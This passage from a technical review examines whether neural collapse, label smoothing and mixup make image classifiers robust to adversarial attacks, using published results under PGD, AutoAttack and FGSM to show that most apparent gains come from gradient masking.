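| Standard | Collapsed | Not collapsed around their true classes | No |
| Adversarial training | Collapsed | Collapsed, with more spread | Yes |
| TRADES | Much less collapsed | Much less collapsed | Yes |

Collapse on clean images is neither sufficient for robustness, as the standard networks show, nor necessary, as the TRADES networks show. Someone judging robustness by this collapse alone could easily confuse a standard network with an adversarially trained one, and might rank a TRADES network below both.

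These conclusions rest on PGD, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack. The finding that standard networks are not robust still holds, because a successful attack is enough to show it. PGD may overstate the accuracy of the two robust methods under attack, but that would matter only if nearly all of their robustness came from gradient masking. This is unlikely, because adversarial training also scores well under AutoAttack on RobustBench.

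Both conclusions come from comparing training regimes, so they don't show whether collapse could predict which networks trained by the same method are more robust. Su and colleagues used two architectures and three runs of each, far too few to test that.

### Robust classifiers in the early layers

Clean and attacked images look equally collapsed in the early layers of a standard network, so those layers might still contain the information needed to classify attacked images. Su and colleagues tested this by building a nearest-centre classifier at each layer. They computed the mean features of each class from the clean training images, then assigned each attacked image to the class with the nearest mean. The attacks reduced the full network's accuracy to about 0%, but classifiers from the early layers were about 40% accurate on attacked images from both the training and test sets.

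This was higher than the accuracy of the same kind of classifier in the layers of an adversarially trained network. Su and colleagues warn that the two accuracies are not directly comparable. A good reason for caution is that each network was tested on adversarial examples made against itself. Those made against an adversarially trained network have to fool a network trained to resist them, so they may alter the images in ways that lower the classifier's accuracy more at every layer.

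The 40% is also not robust accuracy in the usual sense, because PGD targeted the output of the full network rather than the early-layer classifier. An attack aimed directly at that classifier would probably reduce its accuracy a lot. The experiment does suggest that the failure develops as later layers enlarge the perturbation's effect, which in the early features is small relative to the distances between classes. Su and colleagues leave open whether the lower spread in early layers helps or whether those features are just more stable.

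### Does the 2020 claim hold within a single run?

Papyan et al. and Su et al. can both be right, because they measured different things. DeepFool gives an image's distance to the decision boundary, while robust accuracy counts the images whose distance exceeds a fixed budget. If the typical L2 distance doubled during training from 0.07 to 0.14, the DeepFool result would improve greatly, but accuracy at the usual L2 budget of 0.5 would still be close to zero. A standard network might therefore become slightly more robust during neural collapse and still misclassify almost every image under an ordinary attack.

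Adversarial training doesn't show the same trend. In experiments by Su and colleagues, both adversarial training and TRADES led to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls while the network keeps improving on its training images. In the adversarially trained networks, collapse on the training images deepened during this overfitting, so more collapse went with less robustness.

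Near the end of training, the robust test accuracy of these networks rose again. The NC2 measure on test images also rose, so the class means were moving away from the simplex ETF. This pattern appears in the training curves, but no correlation was calculated, and it may have causes unrelated to geometry. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that robustness generally improves as a network approaches the simplex.

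Collapse within a run is also tied to training time, so we could not tell even from a consistent trend which of the two affects robustness. Separating them requires an experiment that changes the geometry while keeping the length of training fixed.

### Imposing collapse by design

Several recent methods push a network towards the simplex ETF rather than letting it form during ordinary training. *3D-ANC* (2025) spaces the class centres of a point-cloud classifier (which recognises objects from sets of points in space) at equal angles, aiming to make it resist attacks. The method is partly motivated by work in which fixing the last layer as a simplex ETF improved accuracy when some classes had many more training examples than others.

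*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) deals with the same kind of imbalance under adversarial training. It puts the weight vectors of the last layer into the columns of a matrix W and adds a penalty to the loss:

‖WᵀW − αI − β11ᵀ‖_F²

I is the identity matrix, and 11ᵀ is a matrix filled with ones. The entries of WᵀW are the inner products between weight vectors, so the penalty pushes these vectors toward equal lengths and equal angles. For vectors of length one, a simplex ETF corresponds to α = C/(C − 1) and β = −1/(C − 1). With β = 0, the penalty would push the weight vectors toward right angles. The justification for the penalty is a theorem that a larger minimum angle between classes gives a larger guaranteed margin against attack.

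The possible gain from angles alone is small when the classes are balanced. Ten unit vectors at right angles are √2, or about 1.414, apart. In a simplex ETF they are about 1.491 apart, an increase of 5.4%, and with 1,000 classes the increase is only 0.05%. Imbalanced data leave more room for improvement, because common classes can push the rare ones closer together. But the guarantee still depends on the ratio of margin to sensitivity. The penalty on W does not limit how fast the features change with the input, so this method relies on adversarial training for that. To measure what the angles contribute, one would have to compare the same adversarial training with and without the penalty, under AutoAttack.

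*CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026), an October preprint, is a cleaner test of geometry on its own. None of its networks had adversarial training. It studies active learning, in which a network repeatedly chooses images for people to label next. The method penalizes the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter, computed from features scaled to unit length at two late stages of a ResNet-50. The penalty applies only when the ratio is above 90% of its starting value, and a second term keeps the classes from moving closer together.

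Alqithami trained six networks for each of 12 conditions on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with labels for 60% of the training images. After training, every network faced AutoAttack at L-infinity 8/255 on all 5,000 validation images. Three conditions chose images in the same way, by picking those where the network was least certain, and differed only in the penalty:

| Penalty on scatter | Log of the scatter ratio | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
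|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 71.46% | 0.010% |
| Fixed strength | 1.00 | 72.26% | 0.000% |
| Strength adjusted during training | 0.47 | 73.36% | 0.003% |

Converted back from the log scale, the ratio of scatter within classes to scatter between classes fell from about 4.0 to about 1.6. Clean accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points, but robustness did not improve. Of the 30,000 images attacked in each of the three conditions, three, none and one were still classified correctly. Across all 12 conditions, average accuracy under attack was between 0.000% and 0.017%.

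This experiment tests the causal claim rather than a correlation, because the penalty changed the geometry while the training schedule stayed the same. The attack was strong enough to rule out most gradient masking. The networks were not perfectly matched, since each later chose different images to label, but this difference is very unlikely to have hidden a real gain in robustness at this budget. The result agrees with the near-zero RobustBench scores of two earlier defences that tried to separate the feature clusters.

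Alqithami proves that no measurement of clean features can guarantee a minimum level of robustness, because two extractors can agree on every clean image and still differ in robustness. The proof uses four images whose class depends on the sign of one feature, and adds a narrow spike to that feature beside each image. The spike is zero at the image but reverses the feature's sign at a distance η, which can be arbitrarily small. The clean logits also stay the same, so adding them to the geometric measures still gives no guarantee. The proof does not show that trained networks fail through such spikes, and Alqithami doesn't claim that they do.

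The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of neural collapse. First, the scatter ratio is not NC1, and at 1.6 the features were still far from collapsing, so the penalty may have been too weak. The standard networks of Su and colleagues largely answer this objection, because they did collapse and their accuracy under attack still fell to about 0%. Second, almost no image survives at a budget of 8/255, so accuracy at that budget would not reveal a modest increase in the distance to the boundary, like the one Papyan and colleagues reported. Alqithami tried smaller budgets only in an earlier pilot study with a different penalty on the features, and found no overall advantage over choosing images at random.

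## Label smoothing: its effect on features and on attacks

Label smoothing changes only the training labels, yet it makes the features collapse faster and further than standard training does. Smoothed networks can also look very robust when tested with PGD, but stronger attacks remove almost all of that robustness. A network's geometry can therefore become more regular while the network stays vulnerable.

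### The smoothed label and its loss

For K classes, label smoothing replaces the one-hot label y with

(1 − δ)y + δ/K

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the amount of smoothing (it has nothing to do with the perturbation δ of an attack). With K = 10 and δ = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 and each of the nine wrong classes gets 0.01. Some papers divide δ among the wrong classes only, which gives 0.90 and about 0.011.

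The loss is still cross-entropy, but every class now contributes to it:

loss = −0.91 ln p_y − 0.01 · (sum of ln p_j over the nine wrong classes j)

This loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the smoothed label. The correct logit then exceeds each wrong one by ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5. With one-hot labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it.

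The second term pushes the scores of the wrong classes to be equal. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.91 and the nine wrong classes share the other 0.09. If each wrong class gets 0.01, the smoothed loss is about 0.500. If one gets 0.05 and the other eight get 0.005 each, it is about 0.540. The standard loss is −ln 0.91, about 0.094, in both cases, because it depends only on the correct class's probability. Guo and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to show that, for a fixed total, the average logarithm of the wrong classes' probabilities is highest when they are all equal.

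Under neural collapse, the features of each class sit at one corner of a simplex ETF and the last layer's weights line up with them, so every wrong class gets the same logit. Label smoothing also gives every wrong class the same target probability, and therefore pushes the features of each training image towards the arrangement that NC2 measures.

### Tight clusters and lost similarities

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, explain the effect on features through distances. The squared distance between a feature vector h and the weight vector of class c is

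‖h − w_c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 w_c · h + ‖w_c‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and the last usually varies little, so a high logit means a short distance. If the wrong classes all have equal logits, the features are therefore equally far from the weight vectors of those classes.

To see this in trained networks, Müller and colleagues projected the features of three classes at a time onto the plane through those classes' weight vectors. They used an AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and an Inception-v4 on ImageNet. Without smoothing, the classes formed broad clusters. With δ = 0.1, the clusters of training images were much tighter and sat at the corners of regular triangles. Smoothing hardly changed accuracy, which went from 86.8% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100, and stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet.

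The tighter clusters contain less information about how images resemble other classes. In one projection, Müller and colleagues compared two similar classes, toy poodles and miniature poodles, with the tench, a fish. Without smoothing, the features varied continuously between the poodles and the tench, so one could measure how much a particular poodle image resembled a tench. Smoothing removed almost all of this variation.

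Distillation, which trains a small student network to copy the outputs of a larger teacher, depends on that information. On MNIST, a teacher trained without smoothing had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. Training the teacher with smoothing lowered its error to 0.59% but raised its student's to 0.91%. Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information the difference between two logits carries about which of 600 training images was the input. The maximum is ln 600, about 6.4. Late in training the estimate fell to slightly above ln 2, about 0.7, the value when the logits carry information only about the class.

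The clusters are less tight on new images. In the CIFAR-100 projection, a cluster that was very tight on training images spread towards the centre on validation images. *MaxSup* (2025) argues that label smoothing compresses the features within each class too much. It attributes this to an uneven penalty, since smoothing restrains overconfidence on images the network classifies correctly but amplifies the error on those it gets wrong.

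### Faster and stronger neural collapse

Guo and colleagues measured the change with the neural collapse metrics. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on each of CIFAR-100 and STL-10, a ten-class set of photographs, for 800 epochs without data augmentation. With label smoothing at δ = 0.05, NC1 and NC2 fell faster than under standard training and ended lower. NC3, the mismatch between the last layer and the class means, was low with both methods.

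Smoothing speeds up training, so the smoothed networks might have lower NC2 only because they are further along. To check, Guo and colleagues recorded NC1 and NC2 every ten epochs and plotted one against the other. At equal NC1, the smoothed networks had lower NC2 on all three datasets. Besides speeding up training, smoothing therefore changes the balance between the two measures, as expected from the argument about equal wrong logits.

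They also solved the unconstrained features model exactly for both losses. In this model, which treats the features as free variables, standard training and label smoothing both end at a simplex ETF. Their solution implies that the correct logit exceeds each wrong one by

gap = ln(K/(δ + s) − K + 1)

where s grows with the penalties on the size of the weights and features. With K = 10, δ = 0.1 and s = 0, the gap is ln 91, the 4.5 found above. More smoothing gives a smaller gap, with shorter features and weights, and the trained networks showed the same shrinkage.

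Both losses have the same ideal geometry, but training with label smoothing gets closer to it. To explain this, Guo and colleagues prove that smoothing makes the loss better conditioned near its minimum, meaning that the ratio of its steepest to its shallowest curvature is smaller, so gradient descent converges faster. The proof varies either the weights or the features while holding the other fixed, and Guo and colleagues offer it as only a partial explanation.

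The features of test images can also collapse onto the wrong class. When Guo and colleagues grouped misclassified CIFAR-10 test images by predicted label, NC1 fell during training for these images too. Their features moved closer to the mean of the wrong class, and the network became more confident in its mistakes.

### Early claims of robustness

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, proposed smoothing as a defence that needs little computation. They tested standard smoothing and three variants that distribute the weight taken from the correct class differently, such as giving all of it to the wrong class with the lowest logit. They attacked the networks with FGSM, BIM (a repeated FGSM much like PGD), DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which minimises the perturbation's size and the correct class's lead at the same time.

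Some of the gains in accuracy were large. On MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.2, standard label smoothing raised a small convolutional network's accuracy under BIM from 11.4% with standard training to 81.7%, while moving only 0.005 of the label's weight. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, smoothing raised accuracy under BIM from 11.7% to 42.1% at a budget of 0.05.

The BIM results give reason for doubt. When the MNIST budget rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the accuracy of the same smoothed network fell only from 81.7% to 81.5%. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.4 lets an attacker remove most of the contrast between the digit and its background. The attack probably got stuck, since it gained almost nothing from the larger budget.

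Standard smoothing helped less against the other two attacks. Under DeepFool, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 3.6% to at most 7.3%, but on SVHN it lowered accuracy from 3.1% to 2.0% or less. Under Carlini-Wagner, it raised accuracy most on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, from 1.5% to 15.9%. But Goibert and Dohmatob say in a footnote that they ran this attack for too few iterations on that network, and that more iterations would have broken the models.

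They argue on theoretical grounds that smoothing shrinks both the gaps between logits and the gradients of those gaps, so each step of an attack changes the gap less. But a smaller gap also needs less change to close. If the gap and its gradient shrink by the same factor, as with rescaled features, the smallest successful perturbation stays about the same.

### Stronger attacks remove the gains

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, tested smoothing against a wider range of attacks. They trained a large network, WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of smoothing (δ). Accuracy under PGD rose substantially only when δ exceeded 0.3, and peaked at δ = 0.9, so they used 0.9 for all later tests. At that value the correct class has a label of 0.19 and each wrong class has 0.09. The logits ranged from about −0.08 to 0.7, compared with −5 to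 15 without smoothing.

The table gives accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255 for this network and for two networks trained on adversarial examples.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% | 84.92% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% | 64.87% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% | 56.12% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% | 55.09% |
| MultiTargeted | 25.02% | 50.34% | 52.55% |
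| Auto-PGD (cross-entropy) | 6.86% | 49.35% | 53.15% |
| Output Diversified Initialization | 0.15% | 49.13% | 52.71% |

Judged by the first four rows, smoothing is the best of the three methods, with higher clean accuracy and almost no extra training computation. The last three rows reverse this. MultiTargeted restarts the search 18 times and aims at different wrong classes. Auto-PGD, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, adjusts its step size during the attack. Output Diversified Initialization restarts 20 times from points chosen to give varied logits, and the smoothed network classified almost no images correctly under it. All three attacks lowered the accuracy of the other two networks by only a few points.

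The PGD results also give reason for caution. PGD with 20 steps of ε/10 did worse than PGD with 10 steps of ε/5, and even worse than the single large step of FGSM, although a search with more steps should normally do at least as well. Larger steps presumably carry the search past a region around the image where the gradient points in unhelpful directions.

The smoothed network's accuracy also depended on where the attack started its search. Under a Carlini-Wagner attack with an L2 budget of 140/255, the network was 37.83% accurate when the search started at the original image but 8.49% accurate when it started at a black image. For the two adversarially trained networks, accuracy differed by less than 2 percentage points between the two starting points.

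In the most convincing test, Fu and colleagues ran PGD against an ordinary network and evaluated the other three on the resulting images, so the attack didn't use the smoothed network's gradients. The smoothed network classified 8.15% of the images correctly, while the adversarially trained and TRADES networks classified 85.15% and 88.63% correctly. So the smoothed network had adversarial examples close to nearly all the test images, and PGD had failed to find most of them when it followed that network's own gradients.

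Fu and colleagues call the robustness from label smoothing incomplete but recommend it where a quick, low level of defence is enough. The transfer result weakens that recommendation, because an attacker needs only an ordinary network trained on the same kind of images.

### How smoothing hides adversarial examples

Label smoothing makes logits small, so the gradient masking can't come from very large logits that make the network almost certain of its answer. At δ = 0.9, a network that matches its smoothed labels gives the correct class a probability of only 0.19, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is far from zero. The masking must therefore come from how the logits depend on the pixels.

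Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, argue that label smoothing makes the loss surface smooth and flat close to the training images but leaves large regions of adversarial examples further out, still within the allowed perturbation size. An attack that starts near the image and takes small steps therefore gets little useful direction from the loss.

Their mathematical argument is weaker than their experiment. They claim that smoothed labels always give weaker training gradients, because a smoothed label is closer to the predicted probability. This is true early in training, but not for a network that has become more confident than the label. If the predicted probability is 0.99, it differs from a one-hot label by 0.01 and from a smoothed label of 0.90 by 0.09.

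Naseer and colleagues deliberately produced masking in adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples from a single-step attack that began at a distant random point, and varied the amount of label smoothing. With one setting of the random start and no smoothing, a 20-step PGD attack reduced accuracy to 0%. Increasing the smoothing to 0.75 raised accuracy under the same attack to about 75%, and clean accuracy stayed high. Training with a ten-step attack greatly reduced the effect, so the masking came from combining smoothing with weak training attacks.

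This matters for published defences that combine heavy smoothing with adversarial training. Naseer and colleagues examined two, Feature Scattering and AvMixup, which had high accuracy under PGD and generally passed the usual checks for masked gradients. They built an attack that takes its direction partly from a second network without masked gradients, and it significantly reduced the accuracy of both defences.

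### Smoothing inside adversarial training

Mild smoothing seems to give a small but real benefit when the network also trains on strong adversarial examples. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) varied the smoothing in PGD-based adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| δ | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
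| 0 | 48.51% | 52.19% |
| 0.1 | 48.76% | 52.74% |
| 0.2 | 49.20% | 53.00% |
| 0.3 | 49.24% | 52.70% |
| 0.4 | 48.83% | 52.71% |

The best label smoothing settings add 0.7 to 0.8 points, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, has a much larger effect. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%. Label smoothing also helps less when combined with other improvements. In a WideResNet of the same depth but twice the width, with a smoother activation function, label smoothing of 0.1 raised the result only from 53.64% to 53.66%.

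Pang and colleagues recommend smoothing of 0.1 to 0.2, and suggest that it works by correcting the network's confidence, since an adversarially trained network is right on only 80% to 85% of clean images. They warn that smoothing can mask gradients and advise anyone who uses it to test carefully.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) uses label smoothing of 0.1 by default. Doubling the smoothing raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points for a vision transformer and lowered it by 0.2 points for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network.

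Other methods replace uniform smoothing with a teacher network's predictions, which give more weight to wrong classes that resemble the image. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that such labels raise the peak robustness of adversarial training and reduce robust overfitting, but that these effects still have no unified explanation. Uniform smoothing erases similarities between classes, while a teacher's labels can preserve them, so a more regular simplex can't easily explain the benefits of both methods.

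### Does more collapse go with more robustness?

Collapse and apparent robustness change differently with the amount of smoothing, δ. Guo and colleagues found that NC1, NC2 and test error stayed nearly the same for δ between 0.02 and 0.8, and that collapse weakened at the extremes. Fu and colleagues found that accuracy under PGD changed greatly within that range and peaked at 0.9. The two groups used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that even the misleading PGD scores don't track the degree of collapse.

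Under the strongest attacks there is little robustness left for geometry to explain. The main gap in this evidence is the amount of smoothing. Fu and colleagues ran those attacks on a network with δ = 0.9, but practitioners usually choose about 0.1, and Guo and colleagues measured the clearest collapse at 0.05. A better test would measure NC1 and NC2 and run the full AutoAttack on the same mildly smoothed networks. Accuracy at 8/255 would probably be close to zero, as it is for standard networks, so the test should also include smaller perturbations, where a slight gain from mild smoothing could show.

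## Mixup: its effect on features and on attacks

Like label smoothing, mixup trains on soft labels, but it also blends the training images. It gives the features of the blended images a regular arrangement. It raises accuracy under single-step attacks, sometimes above that of adversarially trained networks, but multi-step attacks remove most or all of that gain.

### Blending images and labels

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, take two random training images x_i and x_j with one-hot labels y_i and y_j, and train the network on a weighted average of both:

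x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

The weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. As α approaches 0, λ is almost always close to 0 or 1, so mixup becomes nearly the same as standard training.

Suppose x_i is a cat, x_j is a dog and λ = 0.7. A pixel with value 200 in the cat image and 100 in the dog image gets the value 170, and the label becomes 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. The loss is −0.7 ln p_cat − 0.3 ln p_dog, which is lowest, at about 0.61, when the network predicts exactly these proportions. A network that gives the cat 99% and the dog 1% has a loss of about 1.39. Mixup therefore trains the network to become less confident in the cat label as the dog's share of the image grows. Label smoothing, by contrast, gives every cat image the same label.

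Mixup could make a network less sensitive to changes in its input as well as rearrange its features. On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues measured the gradient with respect to the pixels at points between training images and found that it was smaller in a network trained with mixup than in a standard one. But an attack can move an image off the lines between training images, to points this measurement did not cover.

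### Mixing hidden features

Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, apply the same averaging inside the network. For each batch, they pick a layer k at random from a chosen set, compute the features g_k of two batches of images at that layer, and mix them:

g̃ = λ g_k(x) + (1 − λ) g_k(x′)

The later layers process the mixture, and the method mixes the labels in the same proportion. Training updates all the layers, including those before layer k. If the input is the only layer in the set, the method is ordinary mixup.

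Verma and colleagues argue that Manifold Mixup flattens the features of each class, meaning that they vary in fewer directions. Suppose the line from one cat to one dog crosses the line from a second cat to a second dog, halfway along the first line but only 5% of the way from the dog on the second. The first pair gives the crossing point a label of 50% cat and the second gives it 5% cat, but the network can give only one answer there. Ordinary mixup cannot remove this conflict because the pixels are fixed. In Manifold Mixup, the layers before the mixing can move the features until the labels agree, which requires the features of each class to stop varying in directions that lead towards other classes.

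Their theorem makes this precise for an idealised network whose layers before and after k can represent any function. With C classes and D ≥ C − 1 features at layer k, training can fit every mixture perfectly. When it does, the layers after k act as a linear function, and the features of each class lie in a subspace of D − C + 1 dimensions. For 10 classes, this means that each class shrinks to a single point if layer k has 9 features, as in neural collapse, but can still vary in three dimensions if it has 12.

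For C classes, the theorem's formula removes only C − 1 directions however wide the layer is, so it allows much more variation in wide layers. With 512 features and 10 classes, each class can still vary in 503 dimensions. This conflicts with Verma and colleagues' statement that most directions become empty in larger layers.

Verma and colleagues measured the flattening in small fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with mixing at one fixed hidden layer. They computed the singular values of each class's features at the first hidden layer. Each singular value describes how far the features extend along one direction. The last column of the table shows the sum of the smaller values divided by the largest.

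| Training | Largest singular value | Sum of the others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.73 | 78.67 | 1.52 |
| Weight decay | 33.76 | 73.36 | 2.17 |
| Dropout | 28.83 | 77.47 | 2.69 |
| Ordinary mixup | 33.46 | 66.89 | 2.00 |
| Manifold Mixup | 31.65 | 40.98 | 1.29 |

Only Manifold Mixup greatly reduces the sum of the smaller values, which Verma and colleagues take as evidence of flattening. But part of the reduction is a change of scale, since shrinking all the features would lower both columns. The ratio, which does not depend on scale, falls only from 1.52 to 1.29. By this measure, ordinary mixup makes the classes less flat than standard training does.

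In networks with a narrow layer of 12 features, Verma and colleagues again found much smaller singular values within classes, but no clear difference when they analysed all classes together. A participation ratio computed over all classes would therefore probably not show this effect.

Mixing deep features also does little for accuracy by itself. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 97.23% when Manifold Mixup was applied to either the input or the output of one of the first two blocks of layers. Mixing only after the second block gave 95.19%, about the same as no mixing (95.27%).

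### Where blended images land in feature space

Ordinary mixup also produces a clear pattern in the penultimate layer's features. In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) used mixup with α = 1 to train a WideResNet-40-10 and a vision transformer, ViT-B, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. They then projected the features of mixed training images from three classes at a time onto a plane defined by the classifier's weights.

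Mixup labels a mixture of two cat images as a cat, and the mixture's features sit at the cat corner of a simplex for any mixing weight λ. The features of a cat-dog mixture lie in a channel along the decision boundary between the two classes. They are closest to the middle of the channel when λ is near 0.5, and in some plots they become sparse as λ approaches 0 or 1.

The cross-entropy loss helps to explain the channels. If the network matches a mixed label exactly, the cat and dog logits differ by ln(λ/(1 − λ)), which is 0 at λ = 0.5, about 0.85 at 0.7 and 2.2 at 0.9, and becomes large only when λ is very close to 1. With α = 1, half of all mixtures have λ between 0.25 and 0.75, so their logits differ by at most 1.1 and their features stay near the boundary. When Fisher and colleagues instead trained with squared error, where the ideal output is λ itself, the features of mixed images were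 weighted averages of the class features.

Fisher and colleagues also derive the ideal features mathematically, using the unconstrained features model with a separate free feature vector for each pair of classes and each λ, and a penalty on feature length. They assume, but don't prove, that the classifier's weights form a simplex ETF, because the weights of their trained networks moved towards one. Under these assumptions, the features of same-class mixtures point along their class's weight vector and don't depend on λ. The features of a mixture of two classes are a combination of the two weight vectors.

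The ideal channels form a hexagon, but in the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, the channels are longer near λ = 0.5. Fisher and colleagues found that stretching the ideal features this way hardly raises the loss. When they fixed the classifier as a simplex ETF during training, the channels came closer to the hexagon and accuracy was 97.35%, versus 97.30% for the ordinary mixup network.

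In the ideal solution for mixup, unmixed images sit at the corners of the simplex, as they do under standard training. NC1 and NC2 measured on those images could therefore be equally low for both methods, even though the features between the classes differ a lot.

Fisher and colleagues use the channels to explain calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its chance of being right. As λ approaches 0.5, the features move closer to the boundary, so the network becomes less confident and small variations more often cause errors. They did not test robustness, and their argument does not cover deliberate attacks because they treat the features of test images as noisy versions of training features.

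### Attack results by strength

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues tested ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet with FGSM and a ten-step version of it. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4, presumably on a scale of 0 to 255. In the transfer tests, they crafted the adversarial examples against a separate standard network. The table lists accuracies converted from their error rates.

| Attack | Standard training | Mixup |
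|---|---|---|
| FGSM, transferred | 43.0% | 54.0% |
| Ten-step FGSM, transferred | 42.7% | 59.1% |
| FGSM on the network itself | 9.3% | 24.8% |
| Ten-step FGSM on the network itself | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Mixup helps in the first three rows, but the last row shows that it does not make the network robust. Almost every image has an adversarial example within the budget, and ten steps are enough to find it. Under the ten-step attack, mixup's top-five accuracy is 4.2%, lower than the 6.6% of standard training. The transfer results suggest that mixup makes a network's mistakes differ from those of a standard network, which protects it only when the attacker crafts the examples on a different network.

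Verma and colleagues found larger gains under FGSM but did not state the perturbation budget. The adversarial training figures come from an earlier study, so the comparison is only rough.

| Training | CIFAR-10, FGSM | SVHN, FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.32% | 21.49% |
| Ordinary mixup | 71.51% | 56.98% |
| Manifold Mixup | 77.50% | 65.91% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 56.10% | 72.80% |

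On CIFAR-10, both kinds of mixup appear to beat adversarial training by a wide margin. Yet Verma and colleagues report that Manifold Mixup did not significantly improve robustness to PGD and other multi-step attacks. They had expected this, because mixing constrains the network only in the directions of other training examples, while an attacker can choose any direction. (Accuracy did improve on rotated and sheared images, which are not chosen to fool the network.)

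The Manifold Mixup paper checked for gradient masking by running PGD for 200 steps with no limit on the perturbation. Accuracy fell to 1% for ordinary mixup and 0% for Manifold Mixup, and the paper concluded that masking was not the main reason for the gains. The test shows that following the gradients eventually leads to adversarial examples, but not that a single step from the original image goes in a useful direction, so FGSM could still have missed many adversarial examples within its perturbation limit.

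The experiments also don't link flatter features to higher FGSM accuracy. Verma and colleagues measured singular values in small MNIST networks that mixed at one layer, but attacked larger networks that mixed at several. Ordinary mixup gives most of the CIFAR-10 gain under FGSM, even though it did not flatten features on MNIST.

### Why the theory doesn't contradict the PGD results

*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) proves that an approximation of the mixup loss is an upper bound on an approximation of the loss under attack. The theorem covers two-class problems with the logistic loss and assumes that the network classifies every training image correctly.

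They first rewrite mixup so that each image keeps its own label but moves part of the way towards a random other image. For small moves, the mixup loss is then approximately the standard loss plus penalties on the slope and curvature of the network's score. The link to attacks is easiest to see for a linear score θ · x and images that average to zero. For an image with label y (0 or 1) and predicted probability g for class 1, the slope penalty is

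E[1 − λ] · |g − y| · |θ · x|

where E[1 − λ] is the average distance moved, as a fraction of the way to the other image. It equals 1/3 when α = 1. An attack that moves the image by an L2 distance r raises the loss by about r · |g − y| · ‖θ‖. Since |θ · x| is ‖θ‖ · ‖x‖ · |cos(θ, x)|, the penalty equals the effect of an attack with

r = E[1 − λ] · ‖x‖ · |cos(θ, x)|

Mixup therefore penalises a steep score about as much as training against a small attack would.

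Zhang, Deng and colleagues extend the bound to all training images by using the smallest cosine among them, R. If each image has d inputs and an L2 length of at least c√d, the bound holds for L2 attacks up to ε_mix√d, where ε_mix = R · c · E[1 − λ]. It also holds for L-infinity attacks up to ε_mix, because their L2 length is at most ε_mix√d. The same result holds for fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, with the gradient of the score in place of θ.

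The guaranteed budget can be tiny. In a small network trained on 100 artificial data points with ten inputs each, R rose from about 0.00002 to 0.061 during training. An image classifier with R = 0.061, c = 0.5 and α = 1 would have an ε_mix of about 0.010, or 2.6/255, which is a third of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. R would probably be smaller on real images because it is the minimum over the whole training set.

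Zhang, Deng and colleagues say that their analysis applies to small attacks, which they associate with single-step attacks, and they leave larger multi-step attacks to future work. The size of the attack matters more here than the number of steps. Very close to an image, the score is nearly linear, so one step finds a perturbation almost as bad as any PGD can find. At larger budgets the approximation can fail, and PGD can find adversarial examples that the theory doesn't cover.

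Even if both approximations were exact, the bound would allow many errors. A network can't bring the mixup loss to zero, because a prediction that matches a mixed label exactly still has a positive loss. With α = 1, the lowest possible loss averages 0.5 for mixtures of two classes. If both classes are equally common, half of all pairs mix the two, and the overall minimum is 0.25. A misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69, so the average loss under attack could be 0.25 with up to 36% of the training images misclassified. The theorem also doesn't cover robust accuracy on test images.

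### Mixing inside adversarial training

Combining mixup with adversarial training could give the network protection that blending alone does not. Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, mix each image with a more strongly perturbed version of itself. If δ is the adversarial perturbation that PGD finds for an image x, they define a more distant point, the adversarial vertex, and train on points between it and the image:

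x_av = x + γδ, with γ ≥ 1

x̂ = αx + (1 − α)x_av

Here α is a random number between 0 and 1. The label also changes along the line, from one amount of smoothing at x to another at x_av. For example, suppose γ = 2, and the correct class has a label of 1 at x and 0.5 at x_av. At α = 0.5, the training image is x + δ, and its correct class gets a label of 0.75. Ordinary adversarial training would use the same image with a label of 1.

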